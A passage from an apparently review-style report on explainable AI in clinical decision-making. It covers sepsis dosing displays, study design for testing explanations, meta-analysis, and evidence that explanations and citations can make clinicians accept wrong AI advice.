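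Each driver shows how the forecast changes when the developer's program changes that input, which is easier to understand than the input's share of the credit for the forecast. The drivers describe the model, not the effects of treatment, so the summary lists past treatments only in the past course. If they were also listed as drivers, a label such as "two litres of fluid" could make fluid look harmful.

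A separate panel compares the options for the period up to 18:00. It appears only if the developers have evidence for a treatment claim, and its estimates adjust for severity. In this example, the records contain 212 similar patients:

| Option | Similar patients who received it | Estimated 90-day mortality (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor, no more fluid | 96 | 31% (22% to 40%) |
| Vasopressor and more fluid | 71 | 33% (22% to 44%) |
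| More fluid, no vasopressor | 38 | 38% (23% to 53%) |
| Neither | 7 | No estimate: too few similar patients |

The ranges overlap so much that the screen should not highlight one option as the best. Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that the AI Clinician also often gave several doses similar scores, and showing a single recommendation hides this. The doctor can open the list of similar patients and object if, for example, most of them were recovering from surgery.

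The counts must be of patients, not four-hour blocks, because one long stay can supply many blocks. Sivaraman and colleagues' version of the AI Clinician scored a dose if clinicians had chosen it more than five times in that state, which is a very low threshold. The example screen requires at least 30, a number the hospital would have to justify and set before using the system. Even a large count supports only the next step, not a plan for the whole day.

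The whole panel changes to a no-advice state if no option has enough patients, if an essential measurement is missing or out of date, or if the patient belongs to a group that the developers excluded, such as pregnant women. The forecast also disappears if the problem affects it, but the past course stays on the screen. The panel shows the reason and, where possible, a remedy: "No advice: the last lactate result is seven hours old. A new result may allow an estimate." The panel should not be blank or green, because a busy doctor could read either as a sign that the patient is safe.

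## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

A hospital that adds an explanation to a model's advice needs to know whether the explanation improves clinicians' decisions. Researchers can test this by giving some clinicians the advice with the explanation and others the advice alone. Suppose clinicians choose the right treatment in 70% of cases on their own, 80% with the advice, and 81% with the advice and an explanation. A study that compared only the first and last figures would find a gain of 11 percentage points, and readers might credit all of it to the explanation, which added only one point.

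The two versions of the advice should differ only in the explanation. If the explained advice also has a clearer layout or shows a range of doses, any improvement might come from that. Many researchers have the same clinicians work under every condition, which takes fewer people and removes differences in skill between groups. However, clinicians can improve with practice, get tired or remember a case. If the explained advice always comes last, for example, practice may account for part of the gain. Randomising the order of the conditions and leaving time between sessions reduces these problems.

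### Accuracy, switching and weight on advice

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 33 that measured performance, 26 used accuracy. Some studies report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sick patients and the share of healthy patients that a clinician classifies correctly. A clinician therefore can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

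Measuring accuracy requires a known right answer, which is rarely available for a dose. Researchers can instead ask a panel of experts for a reference dose and report the mean absolute error, the average distance between the clinicians' doses and the panel's.

Switching is the rate at which clinicians change a yes-or-no decision after seeing the advice. For quantities such as doses, the equivalent is weight on advice:

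$$w = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{first dose}}{\text{advised dose} - \text{first dose}}$$

Suppose a doctor plans to start the patient with pneumonia on 0.10 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. The model recommends 0.20, and the doctor settles on 0.16. The weight is $0.06/0.10 = 0.6$, because the doctor moved 60% of the way towards the advice. The weight would be 0 if the doctor ignored the advice and 1 if the doctor adopted it completely.

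The weight a doctor gives to the model's advice doesn't show whether the decision improved. When a doctor changes a dose from 0.10 to 0.16, the error falls from 0.08 to 0.02 if the best dose is 0.18, but rises from 0.02 to 0.04 if the best dose is 0.12. The weight is also unreliable when the doctor and model almost agree. A doctor who starts at 0.19, sees advice of 0.20 and ends at 0.21 has a weight of 2, although the dose has changed very little.

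Switching and weight on advice therefore measure influence, and a study must also measure accuracy to show whether that influence was good. Only five of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues measured trust, reliance and performance separately when clinicians estimated fetal age from images.

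### Why a count of studies is not an estimate

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies published between June 2013 and May 2025, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance: five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. The review defined an explanation as anything researchers intended to explain, support or clarify the AI's decisions, so the 13 studies did not all test the same thing.

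Counting the studies that found an improvement gives a study of 30 clinicians the same weight as a study of 300 and ignores the size of each effect. A reported "no effect" often means only that the result was not statistically significant. If explanations raise accuracy by 3 percentage points and six studies each measure the gain with a standard error of 2 points, each study has only about a 32% chance of a significant result. Typically, two of the six would report an improvement and four would report no effect.

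A meta-analysis combines the estimates and gives more weight to the precise ones:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \hat\theta_i / s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the effect found in study $i$ and $s_i$ is its standard error. Combining the six studies would reduce the standard error to about 0.8 points. If their estimates averaged 3 points, the 95% interval would run from 1.4 to 4.6. The six studies would then be good evidence in favour of explanations, even though they seemed to count four to two against them.

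In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They judged a meta-analysis "not feasible" because the studies differed too much in their images, specialties, explanations and designs. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 67,700 diagnostic evaluations, reports that clinicians at every level of training did better with AI. But it compares clinicians with and without AI, so it cannot show what explanations add.

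Ud Din and colleagues found much more support for explanations than Jackson and colleagues did. Of 34 studies that explicitly measured the effect on decisions, 23 had positive results, six mixed, four null and one negative. One reason is that Ud Din and colleagues also included studies that compared explained AI with no AI. In one of their positive examples, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The neurosurgeons were right in 82.5% of cases without AI, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap.

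The prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points gained. The other 0.8 points, about seven more correct readings out of 875, were not statistically significant. The model was about 88% accurate, so the neurosurgeons had little left to gain by following it more closely. They also saw the three conditions in a fixed order, so the seven extra correct readings may have come from looking at the scan again.

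The imaging studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them as having a high risk of bias. Small studies are more likely to produce large effects by chance, and journals tend to prefer striking results. The stricter review's count of five, six and two is probably the better guide, although it too combines results from very different explanations and tasks.

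### Experiments with doses

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) reports the experiment closest to the decision about the patient with pneumonia. 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 cases under four conditions: the patient's data alone, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's suggestion, or that suggestion with a simple display of the measurements that most influenced it. Each doctor saw different patients in each condition, so remembering a case could not affect the comparison.

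The researchers measured how far the AI's advice shifted doses from those chosen by doctors who saw only the patient's data. The suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL per hour, and the explained suggestion shifted it by 85. Both shifted the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. All four shifts were statistically significant, so the advice influenced the doctors, but the explanation did not increase its influence. The doctors spent about 80 seconds on each case in every condition. Their ratings of the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice, so a satisfaction survey could not have replaced the experiment.

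Nobody knew the right doses, so the experiment could measure how much doctors' doses shifted but not whether they became more accurate. An explanation could lead doctors to follow good suggestions more often and bad ones less often without changing the average shift, and this design would miss that benefit. A better explanation might also have had more effect. Some doctors said the listed measurements seemed physiologically implausible, and the suggestions came without a range or measure of certainty. However, Sivaraman and colleagues also found that explanations hardly changed how often doctors agreed with a version of the AI Clinician, which makes the result more credible.

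*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' insulin doses with reference doses from a panel of three specialists. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, first alone, then with the model's dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation of it. Their average error fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89.

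The total fall of 0.25 units was statistically significant, but the 0.12-unit fall that came with the explanation was not. All eight clinicians went through the conditions in the same order with the same patients, so practice could explain some of the improvement, even though at least a week passed between phases. The four clinicians with one to three years of experience became significantly more accurate, while the four more experienced ones changed very little.

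He and colleagues also tested fake explanations, a useful control since people may follow advice more readily just because it comes with reasons. The 2023 sepsis paper describes an earlier non-medical experiment in which both good and poor explanations made people follow advice more. In ten insulin cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the real explanations with randomly shuffled ones. The benefit, scored from accuracy and confidence together, shrank and in places became a loss, especially for junior doctors. The content of the explanations therefore seems to have mattered, although ten cases are very few.

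A safety reviewer should also look at how the researchers produced the real explanations, because they added penalties that pushed the explanations towards what specialists expected. One penalty discouraged explanations that listed rising blood glucose as a reason to give less insulin. Specialists picked the three most important factors for each dose, and the share of these that appeared in the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

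But the penalties changed only the explanation, not the model. If the model had learned to reduce insulin when glucose rises, the revised explanation would tend to hide this. An explanation can therefore help clinicians choose doses closer to the experts' while becoming less faithful to the model.

### Experiments with images

Several of the better results come from marks on medical images. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians chest X-rays, each with a correct diagnosis. Some of the X-rays also had a mark showing where the problem was. The marks improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine doctors by a statistically significant 5.66% (p = 0.042). Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which was not significant (p = 0.120).

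The gains for specialists and non-specialists differ by 2.25%, and the p-values suggest that chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the experiment does not establish that the marks helped only the non-specialists. Because all the advice was correct, anything that made doctors follow it more closely would also have raised their accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that marks can make good advice more effective, but not whether they would help with a model that is sometimes wrong. The final analysis also covered only six X-rays.

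Skin cancer studies have found mixed results on whether explanations improve diagnosis beyond AI support alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians' balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% alone to 72.3% with AI support, but adding explanations did not improve it significantly further (P = 0.34). In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists reached 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations, a significant difference (P = 0.013). These results imply a 95% interval for the gain of roughly 0.6 to 5 percentage points. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did not change.

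One of the best-designed experiments so far concerns bleeding inside the skull. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues first described it in a 2024 abstract, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. Each of 125 participants read 50 head scans in three separate sessions, in random order. One session was without AI, one included a plain AI prediction, and one included a prediction and marks on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on the version later published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees, and the AI was right in 80% of cases.

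Yesil's main figure is an odds ratio of 1.84 for accuracy with correct, marked advice compared with no AI. If readers working alone were right 80% of the time, their odds would be 4 to 1. Multiplying by 1.84 gives odds of about 7.4 to 1, or 88% accuracy. The odds ratio doesn't compare marked advice with plain advice, and it excludes the fifth of cases in which the AI was wrong.

The 2024 abstract gives better evidence about the marks themselves. Participants who saw them were less likely to reject correct advice and performed better, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. The fall in rejections must be relative to predictions shown without marks, since people can reject only advice they have received. Fewer rejections of correct advice would improve decisions overall only if the marks did not make wrong advice equally persuasive.

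More detail can also make decisions worse. In one of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer using AI output with increasingly detailed explanations. They were most accurate with the simplest version. When the researchers added maps of the tumour's location, the clinicians became less accurate and found the output harder to understand.

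### Why some explanations help and others do not

Some of the null results probably come from samples too small to detect a benefit. The 2025 skin cancer study reports a standardised effect of 0.29, which implies that the change in accuracy varied between dermatologists with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 9.7 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, a study that tests each clinician under both conditions needs about

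$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

clinicians. With the same variation as in the skin cancer study, that means:

| True gain from the explanation | Clinicians needed |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 30 |
| 3 percentage points | 80 |
| 2 percentage points | 185 |
| 1 percentage point | 740 |

*Calibrating Reliance* reports experiments in six diagnostic settings, with over 300 medical professionals who made their own decision before seeing the AI's. The AI's advice raised their accuracy by an average of only 2 points. Explaining that advice would probably add less, so most existing studies would be unable to detect the effect.

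Sample size does not fully explain the difference between the two results, though. If explanations in the 2024 skin cancer study had added 2.8 points, as they did in the 2025 study, a comparison with 116 participants would have had about an 87% chance of detecting the gain, assuming similar variation. The studies may have differed in their cases or participants, or the 2025 result may be partly due to chance.

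The task may matter because it determines whether a clinician can check the explanation. A doctor can look at the marked area of a scan and see whether there is blood. A list of important measurements gives a doctor choosing a vasopressor dose much less to check, because the blood pressure and lactate are already on the screen. This would fit the contrast between the marked head scans and the AI Clinician, but the neurosurgeons' heatmaps were also on images and added almost nothing.

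A heatmap also has to mark the right place. According to Ud Din and colleagues, radiologists who tried several heatmap methods on prostate scans complained mainly that the heatmaps located lesions inaccurately, and a companion study found that the methods did not improve detection. In another study of the same task, seven radiologists scored lesions more accurately when they used interactive explanations based on medical concepts. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but this is one of the few tasks on which researchers have tried different kinds of explanation.

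Jackson and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern one patient or decision, from global ones, which describe the model's design and overall performance. In the two studies that found a difference, local explanations led to better performance or more agreement with the AI. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America describes an X-ray experiment with a similar result. When the AI's advice was correct, reviewers were right in 92.8% of cases with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. The comparison suggests that a hospital should prefer local explanations if it wants doctors to accept correct advice, but it does not show that either kind is better than no explanation.

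Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistent benefits from explanations based on examples, such as similar earlier patients. In one study, these raised the accuracy of 16 readers from 78.8% to 80.9%. The largest study of this kind measured understanding, trust and satisfaction among 118 non-experts. Evidence that comparing patients improves doctors' decisions is still limited, although it seems closer to how they already think than reading a heatmap.

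Less experienced clinicians often gain more, as in the insulin study. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes research led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the benefits and risks of explanations for skin diagnosis depended on the user's expertise. Less experienced clinicians have more room to improve, and some studies have found that they follow AI advice more. Both would raise their accuracy if the advice is usually right.

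The pattern has exceptions. In one study from Jackson and colleagues' review, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. The experts may have known enough to judge the reasons given for an uncertain prediction. In the sepsis experiment, the doctors' years of experience had little to do with how closely they followed the AI. An intensive care unit staffed by consultants therefore cannot rely on studies of trainees or of doctors working outside their specialty.

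### Treatment over time and patient outcomes

Very little of this evidence concerns treatment. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 36 were about diagnosis and only three about prescribing. In 12 of the studies, the researchers controlled the advice instead of using a working AI system.

Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. Ud Din and colleagues, who focused on imaging, describe a study in which 45 emergency physicians saw a model's predictions and heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 in their normal work. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another prospective study, at three centres, reported significantly better diagnosis. Jackson and colleagues also cite deployments in which clinicians rejected AI advice that conflicted with their first judgement, so patients' outcomes did not change.

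Ud Din and colleagues note that research on explanations rarely measures what happens to patients. None of their 51 studies followed clinicians long enough to show whether they stop reading a model's explanations, lose some of their own skill or learn when to trust the model.

The sepsis experiment used fixed snapshots of patients, so the doctors never saw how a patient responded to a dose. At a real bedside, the response to the 14:00 dose would help the doctor decide whether to follow the advice at 18:00. A doctor might find an explanation useful at the first decision but ignore it by the fourth. An explanation could also make a bad plan so convincing that the doctor sticks with it after the patient stops responding to treatment.

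Researchers could study this safely with simulated patients whose condition changes after each dose. Half of the doctors would receive plain advice and half would receive advice with explanations. Each doctor would treat a patient for 24 simulated hours and make six decisions. The simulator could calculate the best dose for each decision, so the researchers could measure how accurate the doctors were as well as how much weight they gave the advice. The results would be only as reliable as the simulator, but they would cover a whole course of treatment.

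A trial on real patients would have to be very large. Suppose mortality is 30% with plain advice and an explanation reduces it to 28%. A trial would need about 8,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need even more if the researchers randomised whole intensive care units, because patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. Few hospitals could run such a trial alone. A smaller trial could count hazardous doses instead of deaths, using the definitions from Festor and colleagues' safety study.

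## Testing whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

Safety cases for clinical models often rely on trained doctors to notice and reject dangerous recommendations. If the model is wrong for 15% of patients and doctors reject 60% of the wrong advice, only 6% of patients are treated based on a model error. An explanation could raise or lower that rejection rate, and a study that reports only average accuracy would not show which.

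### More correct decisions and more accepted errors

In an invented example, a model's advice is right for 850 of 1,000 patients and wrong for 150. A clinician who rejects right advice makes a mistake, and one who rejects wrong advice finds the correct treatment. Without an explanation, clinicians accept 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With an explanation, they accept 88% of the right advice and 55% of the wrong advice.

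| Per 1,000 patients | Plain advice | Explained advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 680 | 748 |
| Right advice rejected (error) | 170 | 102 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 90 | 67.5 |
| Wrong advice accepted (error) | 60 | 82.5 |
| Correct decisions | 770 (77%) | 815.5 (81.6%) |

The number of model errors that reach patients has risen from 60 to about 83, an increase of more than a third, yet this explanation would look like a success in an experiment that measured only accuracy.

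If $a$ is the share of advice that is right, and the explanation raises acceptance of right advice by $\Delta_r$ and of wrong advice by $\Delta_w$, accuracy changes by

$$a\,\Delta_r - (1-a)\,\Delta_w.$$

The average here is $0.85 \times 0.08 - 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.0455$. A model's errors count for less in this average as its accuracy rises, so overreliance is hardest to see in the most accurate models, which hospitals are most likely to buy.

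Whether patients are better off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The explanation prevents 68 mistaken rejections but adds 22.5 accepted errors, so it does net harm if an accepted error is more than about three times as harmful as a mistaken rejection. That is quite possible for drug doses, because a doctor who accepts bad advice may give a dose that no colleague would have chosen, whereas the usual result of rejecting good advice is ordinary care.

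### Deliberately biased models

Researchers have to give clinicians wrong advice to see how they respond to it. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations with the model's predictions and 231 did not.

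According to Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*, each clinician had two cases without AI and then six with it. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps on the chest X-ray.

Clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how each kind of advice changed their accuracy. The last figure is calculated from the 2.3-point improvement that Healthcare Dive reports.

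| Advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no heatmap | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | –11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | –9.0 |

With the biased models, heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. The study therefore gives no reason to rely on heatmaps in a safety case as protection against a biased model, though it also does not show that explanations made clinicians more gullible.

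*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, gives an example in which some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heatmap should have revealed the model's bias. The model relied on age, and the heatmap highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae. Bone density can indicate a patient's age but not pneumonia. Developers have caught similar shortcuts with heatmaps, but a clinician who has seen three predictions from a biased model, mixed with three from a sound one, has little chance to notice a pattern.

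### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how well clinicians act as a safeguard in decisions like those about the patient with pneumonia. The study put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and norepinephrine for six patients with sepsis, then saw a recommendation on a screen with four kinds of explanation.

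The researchers had invented the recommendations, and four were safe and two were unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was to dramatically increase vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. The doctors then said whether they would stop a machine from automatically giving the recommended dose.

The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe doses, which includes cases in which the doctor would have let the dose go ahead but asked for a senior opinion. That count is generous, because doctors already wanted senior help in 40% of cases before they saw any advice.

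Doctors will see unsafe advice much less often in practice. If 20 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors with these rates would stop about 17 of them and let three through. They would also stop about 284 safe ones. Some of those objections would be reasonable disagreements about dose, but fewer than 6% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe.

The simulation probably makes the safeguard look better than it is. The doctors had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and a short list of forbidden doses, like the four hazards in the 2022 safety study of the AI Clinician, could block most of them before they reached the screen. Hospitals need the clinician mainly to catch wrong doses that look ordinary, which the simulation did not test.

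Unsafe advice also shifted the vasopressor doses the doctors prescribed, by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors it influenced most tended to be those who asked for help. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about stopping the dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave way and let an unsafe dose go ahead.

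Every doctor saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence, using data from eye-tracking glasses for 19 of the doctors. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, but almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones. That difference was not significant, although 19 doctors are too few to rule out a real one.

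The doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice either. They had examined the patient and chosen a dose before the recommendation appeared, so they may have just compared it with their own dose. They rated the explanations an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations.

### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

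Jackson and colleagues list three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Two of these are also among the five studies they list in which explanations improved performance, so the pattern in the invented example occurs among real clinicians.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those given advice with explanations reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those given advice alone. A hospital that saw only these figures would probably turn the explanations on.

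The other is the X-ray experiment that compared local explanations, here boxes drawn on the image, with global ones, which showed a typical image of the suggested disease. Each of the 220 physicians read eight X-rays, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, they reached the right diagnosis in 23.6% of cases with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones, a difference that could easily be chance. However, physicians followed the advice faster when they had local explanations, whether it was right or wrong.

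That experiment is weaker evidence of harm than its place on the list suggests. All the physicians saw an explanation, so nobody can tell whether advice without one would have misled fewer of them. They looked at each X-ray before the advice appeared, but the researchers did not record a diagnosis at that point, so the low scores may partly reflect difficult images. Even with correct advice, physicians identified the rib fracture in only a little over half of the readings.

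The third study, the only one of the three about treatment, concerned the choice of an antidepressant. Clinicians who knew more about AI did worse in it, which is a reason to doubt that general training in AI will solve the problem.

Jackson and colleagues also found two studies with the opposite result, in which explanations of wrong advice lowered users' trust in the system. One involved mental health professionals using a system for suicide prevention, and the other involved clinicians diagnosing COVID-19. These results are encouraging, but a doctor who trusts a system less may still follow its advice.

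### Language models that cite their sources

Language models can support their advice with references, which look more like evidence than a heatmap does. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system called CORA that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported that answer, and could change their own. CORA's wrong answers were its own mistakes rather than errors planted by researchers.

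Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. To measure appropriate reliance, the researchers calculated two rates, each limited to cases in which the advice could change the result:

$$R_{\text{adopt}} = \frac{\text{right advice adopted}}{\text{physician first wrong, advice right}} \qquad R_{\text{resist}} = \frac{\text{own right answer kept}}{\text{physician first right, advice wrong}}$$

Both should be close to 100%. They were 64.3% and 64.6%, and both varied greatly with the citations:

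| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Own right answer kept | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have judged its citations more favorably. The experiment also had no group that saw the answers without citations.

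The physicians had reason to rely on the citations. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which a majority of raters found a supportive citation, and on 65.8% of the others. The harm came from the few cases in which an answer had a supportive citation but was wrong.

Overreliance can look rare when it is measured as a share of all decisions. CORA's wrong advice led physicians to abandon a right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%), but those 17 are only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, reports a rate of about 7%, also as a share of all assessments made with AI. Wrong advice overturned 38 correct judgements in that experiment, more than the 29 mistaken ones that right advice corrected. A developer who quotes a rate of overreliance in a safety case should give the number of cases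 in which the advice was wrong and the clinician was initially right.

The format of the explanation may matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats in radiology. According to a trade report, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, which also led them to rely on the advice more appropriately. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

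### Why clinicians accept wrong advice

An explanation can help a clinician tell right advice from wrong only if it tends to differ between the two. A list of reasons for a vasopressor dose often looks the same whether the dose is right or wrong. For the patient with pneumonia, "low blood pressure, raised lactate" would fit a sensible dose and a fivefold overdose equally well.

The effect can be worked out with Bayes' rule. If 85% of advice is right, and a plausible explanation comes with 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, then the chance that advice with a plausible explanation is right is

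$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.90}{0.85 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.80} \approx 86\%.$$

Seeing the explanation should hardly increase a clinician's confidence in the advice, but people tend to treat a plausible explanation as evidence that the advice is correct. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible. In an experiment that *AI Consilium* (2026) describes, explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained significant errors.

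Clinicians also have limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* cites earlier research from aviation, the military and medicine that traced reliance on automated advice to how people divide their attention between tasks. Checking an explanation takes effort that a busy doctor may prefer to spend on the patient. In the tumour-cell experiment, time pressure did not make pathologists give in to wrong advice more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. Jackson and colleagues describe another experiment in which time limits made doctors less accurate on their own and relying on AI made up the loss, though the same reliance would do harm whenever the AI was wrong.

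Some explanations cannot reveal a model's error. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists judged how far a cancer had spread using several kinds of explanation. One kind let them check individual lesions but not the logic used to derive a stage from them. Another kind matched their clinical reasoning, and they trusted it most. Similarly, a ranking of blood results will not show a doctor that a patient has a leaking heart valve if the valve was not among the model's inputs. A reviewer should therefore ask which of the model's known hazards an explanation could expose.

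### Deciding before seeing the advice

A hospital could require doctors to enter their own dose before the model's recommendation appears. Doctors would then have their own dose to compare with the recommendation, as in the simulated ward, and the hospital would have a record of every decision that the advice changed.

The evidence on average accuracy does not favour withholding AI advice until clinicians have made their own judgement. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians who used AI throughout did as well as those who consulted it afterwards, and sometimes better. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that clinicians performed better when they saw the advice first. A 2026 randomised trial, summarised in *AI Consilium*, found that AI improved diagnosis both as a first and as a second opinion.

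However, these results combine right and wrong advice. If the advice is usually right, a rule that makes doctors keep their own answers can lower average accuracy and still stop more of the model's errors, the reverse of the invented example. A hospital might reasonably accept that tradeoff for a dose that could kill the patient, but it would be relying on an effect these studies did not measure.

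### Stated uncertainty and the record on similar cases

Another option is to tell the clinician how reliable the advice is. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians diagnosed heart attacks more accurately when they saw an algorithm's stated certainty, but their performance fell when that certainty was high.

Clinicians can judge advice by the model's record on similar cases instead of the model's confidence. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend this for physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, based on a controlled study of 272 participants. They write that the record was especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident".

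The participants in *Beyond Predictions*, the original report by Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), were American adults recruited online, not physicians. They were asked to guess whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The model was right in 32 of 40 cases. In four of its eight errors, the confidence or track record shown on the screen was suitably low, and in the other four it was misleadingly high.

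Participants without AI were right 78.0% of the time, and those who saw only the model's answer were right 79.0% of the time. Accuracy was 79.6% when participants were also told that the model was 80% accurate, 82.5% when they saw its confidence in each case, and 81.5% when they saw its accuracy for similar people. The last two groups did significantly better than participants without AI. But the group that saw the model's accuracy for similar people scored only 2.5 points higher than the group that saw only its answer, and given the size of the groups, this difference could be due to chance.

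Behzad and colleagues' results for accepted advice are more useful for a safety case. The table gives the odds that participants followed the model, relative to participants who saw only its answer:

| Shown with the answer | Model right | Model wrong, reliability shown as low | Model wrong, reliability shown as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Record on similar cases | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

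Confidence and the record on similar cases both helped people reject errors that came with a low figure. When the figure was misleadingly high, both made people more likely to accept the error than if they had seen no figure, so the 2026 claim is misleading. This increase was smaller for the record on similar cases than for confidence, but the difference was not significant.

The study also differed from medicine because participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which a doctor choosing a vasopressor dose never does. Measuring the model's record on similar cases requires known right answers, which don't exist for these doses. A developer could therefore tell the doctor how close the model's blood pressure forecasts came for patients like the one with pneumonia, but not how often its doses were correct.

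General descriptions of a model's weaknesses have had mixed effects. In one task in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people who read such descriptions became more accurate mainly because they relied on the AI more in cases the descriptions did not mention. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warnings made people adopt less of an AI's bias, but its experiments used only fictitious patients, tissue samples and diseases.

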